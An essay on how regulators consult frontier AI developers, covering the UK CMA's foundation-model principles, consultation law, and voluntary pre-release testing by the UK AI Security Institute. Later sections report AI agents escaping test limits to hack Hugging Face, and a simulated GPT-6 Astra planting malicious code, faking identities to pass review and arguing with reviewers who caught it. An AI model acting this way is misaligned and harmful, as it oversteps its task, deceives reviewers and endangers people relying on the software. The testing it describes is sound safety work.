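# Consultation between regulators and frontier AI developers, and how it shapes AI governance principles

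## What happens when a regulator consults an AI developer?

Government officials usually talk to frontier AI developers before deciding what to ask of them. These are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Consultation, in the broad sense, means that a public body seeks views or information before it makes a decision. It ranges from a public call for written comments to a closed meeting with one firm's policy team.

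Some of the public bodies involved are not regulators in the full sense. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is one, since it enforces competition and consumer law. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government but is not a full regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share those models and relies on their goodwill. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of a federal standards agency and also tests by agreement.

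### Why each side wants the conversation

Officials consult a developer because it knows what they don't about what a model can do, what it costs to build and test, and where it has already gone wrong. This information gap is widest for models that a company runs only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that whether a law covers a company may depend on facts, such as how much computing power went into training a model, that the regulator has no authority to demand until it has established that the law applies.

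New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. California's SB 53 has no such register, so regulators must identify the companies themselves. Both laws require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A government without such a law has to ask developers for this information.

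Costs are also hard to check from outside. The research organisation RAND doubted that self-regulation was adequate for AI security, given the competitive pressure on companies, but also warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and hurt American competitiveness. Judging whether requirements are too strict depends on cost figures that are mostly held by the developers, who have an obvious reason to give high estimates.

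Developers want rules they can accept, and it is easier to change a draft than a statute. Some also get technical help. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described officials working directly with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before the systems come into wide use. Companies also know that staying away may lead to a binding rule. The prospect of such a rule if voluntary action falls short is called a regulatory threat. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, made a mild one in the authority's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* (2023), where she praised collaboration and added that the CMA was "ready to intervene where necessary".

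A regulator that relies on the industry for its facts may end up seeing the problem as the industry does. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Some scholars use the term more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies it to any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would count every successful comment letter as capture, so the narrower one is more useful. One route to regulatory capture is information capture, in which a company gains influence by controlling the technical information a regulator relies on, or by overwhelming the regulator with it.

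### Six forms of dialogue

The forms differ most in how much the public can see and in whether the regulator owes anyone a reply.

| Form | Who takes part | What the public sees | Must the regulator answer what it hears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open written consultation (UK) | Anyone | The proposal, then a government response | It must weigh the replies conscientiously; official guidance also asks for a published response |
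| US notice and comment | Any interested person | The proposed rule, most of the comments and the final rule | It must consider relevant comments and state the basis and purpose of the rule |
| Bilateral meeting | Officials or ministers and one company | Often nothing about the content | No |
| Invited drafting workshop | Developers and others whom the organiser admits | Usually drafts and a final text | Only so far as the rules of that process provide |
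| Voluntary testing agreement | Government testers and one developer | An announcement, sometimes pooled findings | No |
| Summit negotiation | Governments and invited companies | The final declaration or list of pledges | No |

The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) tell departments that run an open written consultation to state how many replies they received and explain how those replies informed the policy. Departments are to respond within twelve weeks or explain why they have not. The previous edition, *Consultation Principles 2016* (2016), stated that it had no legal force.

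American comments are easier to access because most federal agencies post them on a public website, regulations.gov, but the public record is incomplete. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) draws on 13,698 comments from 40 federal AI dockets, the files in which an agency collects papers on a proposed rule or a request for information. Obtaining 146 of those comments required freedom-of-information requests.

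Bilateral meetings leave the least public record. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Among other things, she asked what discussions the government had held with frontier developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing safety controls. That the MPs whose job is to scrutinise such discussions had to ask about them suggests that little of what is said reaches the public.

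Participants in an invited drafting workshop work on a text, unlike those in a meeting. The EU used this method for its code of practice on general-purpose AI.

Testing agreements give the government the most direct access to a company's technology. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the model's underlying capabilities, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated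 to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Testing a working model narrows the information gap between the company and the government more than any written reply could, though the public learns little beyond the fact that testing took place.

At summits, heads of government want an announcement by the last day, and companies supply pledges for it. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Computer Weekly reported the following year that MPs were worried by reports that the institute had been unable to access some of them.

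### Four kinds of output

These dialogues produce four kinds of text. What separates them is who can enforce them and what a breach costs.

A principle is a general statement of what good conduct looks like. The CMA's 2023 list had seven, including accountability, choice and fair dealing. Nobody can take a company to court for breaching a principle, and a breach carries no penalty of its own. A breach may still matter indirectly, because the CMA announced that its principles would inform how it used new powers then before Parliament. A developer could therefore read them as a guide to where the CMA would look first.

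A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government that no law obliges a company to make or keep. It is more specific than a principle, and a journalist or an MP can check whether the company has kept it. Breaking it damages the company's reputation and perhaps brings a binding rule closer, but the government has no remedy. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly by publication. If the report is right, a third party's request was enough to suspend the arrangement, and AISI had no legal means to insist on access. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and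 Trade Committee, 2026) concludes more generally that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

A code of practice spells out how to meet a legal duty. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that the European code details how to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate. Following the code is one way to show compliance. A company that ignores the code does not break the law by that alone, but must show compliance another way. The penalties are for breaching the duties in the Act. Lawyers call this arrangement co-regulation, in which the law sets the duty and the regulated companies help write the detail.

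A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties or orders. The disclosure duties in New York and California are binding, but Britain has no equivalent for frontier models. Smith (2026) reported in October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that ministers had tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms. With such a power, AISI would no longer have to rely on developers' goodwill when it requests a model.

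### What the law requires of a consultation

English law leaves ministers free to decide most things without consulting anybody. The Court of Appeal, in *R (on the application of The National Council for Civil Liberties)* (2025), restated that the common law recognises no general duty to consult. A duty can come from a statute, from a promise to consult, from an established practice of doing so or, exceptionally, from the conspicuous unfairness of not doing so. But an authority that chooses to open a consultation must run it properly, even if nothing obliged it to start. The judges' yardstick comes from a 1985 case against Brent council, *Gunning*, and has four parts:

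1. The authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently.
3. It allows adequate time for that.
4. It conscientiously takes the responses into account when it decides.

After losing part of its government funding for council tax relief, a London council asked residents how to share out the cut among claimants. It never mentioned that it could instead raise council tax, trim services or draw on reserves, and only about 20 of 1,287 responses touched on such alternatives. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court declared the consultation unlawful but refused to order a new one because that would have been disproportionate. People who challenge a consultation in court often win more than that. According to a Legal Action Group textbook,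 failing the tests usually makes the consultation unlawful, and a court may quash the resulting decision.

The American procedure comes from the *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946. Under section 553 of the National Archives' copy, an agency that wants to make a rule publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice gives the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues. Anyone interested may then send in data, views or arguments. The agency considers the relevant submissions, issues the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, and normally publishes it at least 30 days before it takes effect.

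Section 553 exempts military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, general statements of policy, and cases where the agency finds good cause to skip notice and comment. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, observed in its Recommendation 76-5 that many agencies invite comments on policy statements anyway.

Most of the dialogue between governments and AI developers falls outside both sets of duties. In the United States, a testing agreement or a company's pledge to the White House is not a rule, so it doesn't trigger the notice-and-comment procedure. The reasons in England are set out in the 2025 case, in which the Home Office had discussed new restrictions on protest with police bodies but not with anyone representing protesters. The civil liberties group Liberty argued that this was a consultation, and an unfairly one-sided one. A lower court agreed, but the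 Court of Appeal did not, although it struck down the regulations on another ground. It held that whether talks amount to formal consultation depends on their purpose and character, and that these talks were "essentially intra-governmental".

An AI company is not an arm of the state, so the court's wording about arms of the state would not protect a minister's meeting with OpenAI, but an older ruling that the court endorsed probably would. In 2013 personal injury lawyers complained that the justice secretary had discussed a cut in their recoverable costs with insurers but not with them. The judges held that a meeting with one interest group does not become a consultation, "even where representations from that group have, in fact, proved decisive". Other cases exclude broad policy documents, because the Gunning tests apply only where an authority proposes a specific decision likely to have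 a direct effect on a person or a defined group. It is therefore hard to see how the tests would apply to a set of high-level AI principles, however many people the regulator had invited to discuss them.

It is slightly perverse that a department takes on duties of fairness when it sets out to hear arguments for and against a concrete proposal, but may take on none when it speaks only to developers. In *Another twist in the consultation case law*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, which had acted for a charity supporting Liberty's challenge, read the judgment as further narrowing what counts as formal consultation and complained that it gave little guidance on where the limit now lies.

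The judges in the insurers' case left it to voters to seek any remedy for unequal access. Parliament can also question developers itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that on 13 October 2026, MPs put the testimony of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned them in public about how they work with AISI.

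## How did the UK competition regulator arrive at its AI principles?

The CMA probably had no legal duty to consult on its AI principles, yet it spent eleven months doing so. It published a draft, a final text and a long account of the comments it received in between. Readers can therefore compare the draft with the final text and look for reasons behind each change, which is rarely possible with talks between officials and AI developers.

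### From launch to first draft

The review began on 4 May 2023, after a government white paper in March had asked regulators to apply five general AI principles in their own fields. It covered foundation models, which are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many purposes.

In the CMA's launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), Cardell and then-chair Marcus Bokkerink chose three themes: what might keep new firms from developing models, how the models might affect competition in markets such as search and office software, and how false or misleading output might harm consumers. They left out artificial general intelligence, most questions of AI alignment, jobs, copyright and data protection, saying other authorities were better placed to deal with them. The resulting principles are about markets and consumers, and have little to do with the catastrophic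 risks that AISI focuses on.

The CMA planned to read existing research, send short information requests to AI labs and their suppliers, customers and investors, and hold bilateral meetings. Anyone else had about four weeks, until 2 June, to write in. The CMA had not yet published a proposal for comment. It warned respondents that it might use their information in its competition and consumer work, or pass it to another enforcement authority. Developers therefore had some reason to be careful about what they volunteered, because the CMA could later investigate them.

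The CMA did not intend to publish summaries of the evidence it received, although it might include some of it in its report. Before publishing any commercial information, it has to consider whether doing so could significantly harm the business concerned.

By 18 September 2023 the CMA had engaged with more than 70 stakeholders, including model developers, businesses that use the models, consumer groups and academics, and had proposed seven principles. The law firm Akin, in *UK CMA Publishes Thoughtful Report on AI Foundation Models*, understood the accompanying report to mean that regulation was not needed at that stage and could hinder competition and innovation. If Akin is right, the CMA had decided against a binding rule before it consulted on the draft, so that consultation did not cause the decision. But developers had also taken part in the first round, and the public can't see what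 they said.

The CMA then said it planned to speak to leading developers, naming Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic, as well as consumer groups, challengers, academics, governments and other regulators. Its technical report, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), records meetings with over 30 stakeholders about the draft, a workshop for 45 people from civil society and universities, talks in the United States with developers and others, and a final round with about 20 stakeholders in 2024. The report does not list the companies that took part or disclose how many of the meetings about the draft were with developers.

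### How seven principles became six

The CMA published its final principles on 11 April 2024 in a short update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024). Readers could not look up the reasons for the new text until 16 April, when the CMA published the feedback in its technical report.

Stakeholders strongly supported the use of principles, and almost all of them thought the draft covered the right issues. This support carries less weight because a company takes on no legal duty by endorsing a principle. Stakeholders mostly asked for clarity. Some wanted to know which firms in the supply chain each principle was meant for, what words such as "open" and "consumer" meant, and how the principles related to the new powers then before Parliament.

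The table sets out the CMA's headline wording, slightly shortened in places. "Deployers" are businesses that build a model into a product or service.

| Principle | Proposed, September 2023 | Final, April 2024 | Who asked for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ongoing ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Ongoing ready access to inputs | The CMA explained no change |
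| Diversity | Sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed | Sustained diversity of business models and model types | The CMA gave its own reason; unnamed stakeholders had made a related point |
| Choice | Sufficient choice for businesses | Sufficient choice for businesses and consumers | Nobody credited |
| Flexibility | Freedom to switch between models or use several | Merged into Choice | Nobody credited |
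| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive conduct, including self-preferencing, tying or bundling | No anti-competitive conduct, with added text on partnerships | Nobody; stakeholders were content with the draft |
| Transparency | Consumers and businesses get information on the risks and limitations of generated content | Consumers and businesses have the right information about models' risks and limitations | Unnamed stakeholders, who disagreed with one another |
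| Accountability | Developers and deployers are accountable for outputs provided to consumers | Developers and deployers are accountable for model outputs | "Stakeholder feedback", with no names |

The CMA merged Flexibility into Choice because, it explained, the two principles had the same underlying aim. The full final text, which Meta's policy programme Open Loop reprints in *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles*, includes the freedom to switch under Choice. Customers should be able to use several services without getting locked in, and to take their data with them when they leave. The law firm Mills & Reeve mistakenly told clients in *CMA publishes final principles on AI Foundation Models* that accountability had replaced flexibility, although accountability was already on the September list.

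The final Choice principle also calls for services to be interoperable, meaning they work with one another. Some stakeholders had questioned whether this was technically feasible for models built on different architectures and data, and others thought the industry would need common technical standards first. The CMA acknowledged the difficulty but kept interoperability in the principle. It added that standards written by a few established firms were unlikely to serve the wider market.

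The fair dealing principle is the best evidence that the CMA was willing to make revisions without being asked. The principle covers self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products on its platform, and tying and bundling, in which it makes customers take one product with another. According to the technical report, no stakeholder suggested that the principle needed revision. The CMA still added that firms should play by the rules and should not use partnerships or vertical integration (owning several stages of the supply chain, such as the data centres, the model and the app) to insulate themselves from competition. This addition affects the largest companies most.

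The change to the Diversity principle matches stakeholders' comments more closely. Stakeholders encouraged policymakers to treat openness as a spectrum, since a company can release some parts of a model and withhold others. The CMA replaced "open and closed" in the headline with a reference to model types. It said it wanted to cover the widest range of diversity, and it didn't attribute the change to anyone. In the longer text, the CMA still credits open-source models with lowering barriers to entry.

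Stakeholders disagreed about transparency. Several thought that people should always know when they are dealing with AI. Others did not, and one argued that repeatedly notifying a customer who had knowingly signed up for an AI product would make the experience "clunky". Under the final text, deployers should make it clear when a service uses a foundation model.

The principle is vaguer about what developers should give deployers, describing it only as "the right information". The CMA had heard that competition gives developers strong reasons to publish a model's performance and accuracy, but that they have no equally strong reason to publish its weaknesses. A developer that withholds these weaknesses can probably still argue that it has met the principle.

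Accountability is the only principle that the CMA specifically said it amended because of stakeholder feedback. Stakeholders broadly agreed that developers and deployers share responsibility for what a model produces. Some also argued that the law should apply to "bad actors" who deliberately misuse a model. The CMA accepted in its commentary that users may be accountable for their own conduct, and told developers and deployers to allow for misuse when they design their systems, but it did not add users to the principle itself. The final wording makes each firm responsible for "what they control in the value chain". This favours developers whose models other companies adapt, although the principle also requires them to give those companies enough information to protect consumers.

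None of this shows which company persuaded the CMA of anything. The technical report attributes comments to "one stakeholder", "some stakeholders" or, occasionally, "one developer". It names organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, when citing their public arguments. One developer told the CMA that closed models are easier to monitor for harm, and that bad actors can more easily strip the safeguards from open ones. It would help to know whether that developer sells closed models, but the report doesn't name it.

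### What the CMA did not soften

The CMA's tone hardened during the review. Cardell gave a speech in Washington on the day the CMA published the final principles, and the CMA summed it up by quoting her: "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." The concerns were about Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which the CMA had found were involved in an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments.

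The CMA was concerned that some firms operate at both ends of the AI market. They supply the chips, cloud computing and data that model developers need, and they also own the phones, search engines and office software through which customers reach a finished model. Such a firm could deny a rival computing power or steer its existing customers towards its own model, and it might well want to, since AI threatens its established business. The CMA accepted that partnerships can also help competition, and that an independent developer may need one to survive. But it pointed out that some of these deals fall outside the merger rules, and that the firms may have structured them to do so.

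Four of the six firms had been on the CMA's list of developers to consult. The other two companies on that list, OpenAI and Anthropic, had large partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The regulator's contact with the industry therefore did not make its assessment of the industry more favourable, which is evidence against simple regulatory capture, at least at this stage of the work.

The CMA also described the powers it was ready to use. It promised to step up its use of merger control and published a list of warning signs in a partnership:

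- One partner already has power over an input that is critical to developing models.
- The models involved are highly capable and have significant potential.
- One partner has power in a market where companies use, or could use, the models.
- One partner gains influence over how the other develops or deploys its models.

The regulator was already examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the cloud computing market. It would also consider AI when deciding which digital activities to investigate under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, and it named computing power, mobile platforms, search and office software as possible candidates. The bill would also let it fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

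The CMA agreed with part of the industry about the risks of regulation. Stakeholders had told it that disproportionate regulation could hurt open-source models. In its technical report, the CMA warned that rules only large firms can afford to follow would keep smaller rivals out, and it asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. This agreement is poor evidence that the industry influenced the CMA, because a competition authority would probably think this anyway.

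### Meta tests the principles

The CMA had urged companies to align their practices with the principles. The most detailed published check on whether they could do so came from Meta, one of the six firms in the CMA's warning. Meta designed its Open Loop UK programme and ran it with the consultancy Accenture, which recruited the participants and did much of the research. Their report appeared in February 2025.

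Open Loop brought together 14 organisations in Britain, including start-ups, large companies and public bodies. Most built applications on other companies' models, adapted those models or used them. In September and October 2024, each organisation completed a 20-question survey and sent representatives to an hour-long interview. A separate group of experts from think tanks, trade bodies and universities commented on the research plan and early findings. Participants, experts and CMA officials also met at a round table in London.

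None of the 14 participating organisations reported a high level of familiarity with the principles at the start. Six (43%) called themselves "somewhat familiar" with them, three (21%) expressed general familiarity and five (36%) had little or no knowledge. The principles were only a few months old. Awareness among British businesses in general is unlikely to have been higher, since these organisations had agreed to join a programme about AI competition policy. Accenture's own foreword to the report refers to seven principles, the number in the draft.

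Participants also found the text ambiguous. They confused Diversity with Choice, often using "Choice" for ideas that belong under Diversity. The report describes interoperability as the main concern of Choice and suggests renaming the principle after it. That would bring back something close to the Flexibility principle, which the CMA had merged into another principle a few months earlier.

Most participants understood the principles better than they could apply them. Only 14% of respondents (two organisations) thought they could act on the Access principle, and 28% thought they could act on Fair dealing. They could not tell which companies Access was meant for, how much transparency would be enough, or whether the CMA would use the principles against them in an enforcement case. The law firm Mills & Reeve had earlier also found it uncertain what the principles require a business to do.

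The findings on awareness and clarity are believable, partly because Meta had no obvious reason to invent them. I trust the recommendations less. They include encouraging the use of open-source models, and Meta releases its Llama models for others to download and build on. They also include speeding up reviews of partnerships, and Meta was one of the firms whose partnerships worried the CMA. Participants in the report rated open models above closed ones for transparency and ease of development, but only one organisation, 7% of participants, reported any experience with fully open models. In his foreword, Chris Yiu, Meta's policy director for northern Europe, also encouraged the CMA to fulfil its mandate "by accelerating growth in the AI sector".

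Open Loop is a form of dialogue between a developer and a regulator. Meta picks the question, pays for the research and invites the officials. The CMA then receives the results as the views of 14 British organisations, which are harder to dismiss than a submission from Meta.

### What the CMA has done with its powers

The participants' question about enforcement was fair, because the CMA's AI merger reviews ended without any prohibitions or remedies. The CMA decided in May 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules. It reached the same conclusion about Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September and Google's in November.

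Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an American start-up, and the CMA held that a hiring deal of this kind could count as a merger. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. The CMA also reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI from December 2023 to March 2025. It concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

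These cases depended on statutory tests, such as how much influence one company had gained over another and how large the target's British business was. Breaching the principle that powerful partnerships should not reduce others' ability to compete was not enough to bring a deal within the statute. The CMA had foreseen this in April 2024, when it wrote that some arrangements might be problematic even if merger control could not remedy them. In the three deals that did not qualify, and in the OpenAI case, the CMA never reached a full assessment of whether competition had suffered, though all five deals may have done no harm.

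The digital markets powers have had more effect. They came into force in January 2025, and that October the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows it to impose binding requirements on the company's conduct. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features that answer a search with generated text, but not Google's Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. The CMA was moving from principles to an enforceable duty, but the duty would apply to Google because of its long-established market power in search, not because it develops foundation models.

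The principles have hardly changed. The CMA restated them in a strategic update later in 2024, according to Burges Salmon's *Competition and Markets Authority releases strategic update on its approach*. It had also promised a further update on foundation models for that autumn. In December 2025, the timetable on the review's web page, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), still ended with the technical report of 16 April 2024. On the same page, the CMA says more loosely that it continues to monitor AI markets and "may publish further AI updates externally from time to time".

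In its April 2024 update paper, the CMA gave one sentence to "autonomous AI", systems that complete complex tasks with little human supervision, and added the words "if developed". Companies now sell such agents widely. When an agent chooses a supplier or makes a purchase for its user, the CMA's earlier concerns about self-preferencing and lock-in apply more directly, because the user may never see the alternatives. The Choice and Fair dealing principles are general enough to cover this, but they give developers no clearer idea than before of what they would have to do differently.

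## What has the UK government obtained from developers without a law?

The CMA can act against a company that breaks competition or consumer law. Ministers have no similar power to address the risks of the most capable models, because Parliament has never passed a law on frontier AI. Since 2023 they have relied on agreements under which developers let government scientists test models before release. Ministers have learned things from those tests that nobody could learn from the finished product. But in September 2026 the White House asked two of the companies to hold back their new models.

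### The 2023 white paper and its conditions for a law

The voluntary approach goes back to the white paper that prompted the CMA's review. In March 2023 the Conservative government proposed five principles for AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

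Regulators had no statutory duty to apply the principles. The government expected that Parliament might later require them to have regard to the principles, but wanted to see how the voluntary version worked first.

The consultation ran for twelve weeks, until 21 June 2023, and drew more than 400 written responses from companies, trade bodies, universities, charities and individuals. The government replied in February 2024 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the UK's approach, along with start-ups and many people in universities and civil society. The approach had clear appeal for the four companies because it gave them no new legal duties and left AI regulation to existing regulators,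 for whom Donelan announced £10 million.

The department nevertheless accepted that highly capable general-purpose models pose a problem for a system that regulates AI sector by sector, because they are used across all sectors and no single regulator is responsible for them. It therefore argued for binding requirements, at some point, on the few organisations that develop these models, and expected that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures. But it would legislate only when "confident that it is the right thing to do".

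Ministers would consider binding measures only if existing safeguards proved inadequate to the risk, existing legal powers were insufficient, and they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Ministers also wanted to be sure that a law would not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

Each condition is sensible, but together they make it hard for anyone outside government to tell when a law is due. The department also wanted understanding of the risks to mature first. More than two years later, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), recorded continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, so waiting for experts to agree may delay a law indefinitely.

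### A bill that ministers kept postponing

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but did not include an AI bill. In November, Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said the government would legislate within a year to turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI more independent of ministers.

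After Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, which would have required companies to hand over large models to AISI for testing. Ministers wanted to align with the new American administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June 2025 they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would not appear before 2026. The government still had not introduced one by September 2026, according to *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026).

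Nothing in this history shows that lobbying by a developer stopped the bill. Developers may not have needed to lobby against it, since companies benefit if ministers already believe that a rule will drive investment away.

According to the Guardian, officials returned to the idea of compulsory testing in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in 2026, and the science department that ran the 2023 consultation no longer exists. Kanishka Narayan attends Cabinet as AI minister, and his post is split between the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade.

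In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, Narayan had begun his reply by arguing that science, technology and AI would lead the country's future prosperity (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September 2026 about the Hugging Face hack, Chi Onwurah asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

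She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked when the government would consider such a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. Recusal can keep a person out of particular decisions at ARIA, but it doesn't address a former adviser's knowledge of how ministers think, which is presumably part of what any company wants from a lobbyist.

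Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee also objected that large developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the businesses that deploy their models, since those businesses often have less power and are less able to spot risks. The CMA had addressed responsibility along the supply chain only through a principle, which cannot override a contract.

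### What developers give AISI

AISI's access depends on the promise developers made at Bletchley Park in 2023 and on arrangements it has since made with individual companies. According to a Westminster Brief transcript, a minister told Parliament in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. The minister said this included Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills.

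Early access is useful mainly because AISI, like CAISI, can test a model with its safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, which AISI ran before OpenAI released the model.

AISI examined whether Astra would attack outside targets when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test, as other AI systems had recently done in real incidents. It used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so Astra could not touch a real system. AISI also had OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, switched off.

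In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 fewer tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra typically chose an outside software project, wrote the malicious code and created fake identities to submit it for human review. Sometimes it first built trust with harmless contributions, or argued against reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

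AISI then stated more plainly that anything not on the list of targets was out of bounds. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This result is useful to developers and to any company that gives an agent instructions. AISI acknowledges that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. The real attack rate could be lower, but these tests can't show by how much.

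On 1 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published another test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The targets were in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier tests of this sort usually contained a weakness that the designers had planted for the model to find. AISI planted none and reviewed the security of the design. Both models still got through, again with their safeguards disabled.

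The government has gained a lot from a voluntary arrangement. Ministers learn what an unfiltered model can do from their own staff, more than 100 of whom are technical specialists, and do not have to rely on OpenAI's account. But AISI cannot enforce its findings. If it had judged Astra too dangerous to release, it could have warned OpenAI, but OpenAI could lawfully have released the model anyway.

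### The White House request

The arrangement started to fail on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

Lack of time does not explain it. METR, an American research organisation that assesses AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the launch (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with a staff member. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before publication, so METR's assessment was not a full substitute for a government test.

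Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

On 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported the request, which had come from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the policy for every new frontier model had been for American officials to test it first, "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners abroad. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

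Anthropic appears to have complied, although it declined to comment. It had reason not to treat the US government's request as optional, because in June that government had temporarily used export restrictions to stop foreign users from getting two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

OpenAI's actions are less clear, and it declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report, so OpenAI must have shared that model before release. But it may have done so before the White House asked it to stop, and the results do not show whether it also shared Sol or Luna.

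The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The White House and the two companies had not immediately responded to the report, according to a Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was longer for Anthropic, which had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI 40 days before the Telegraph's report.

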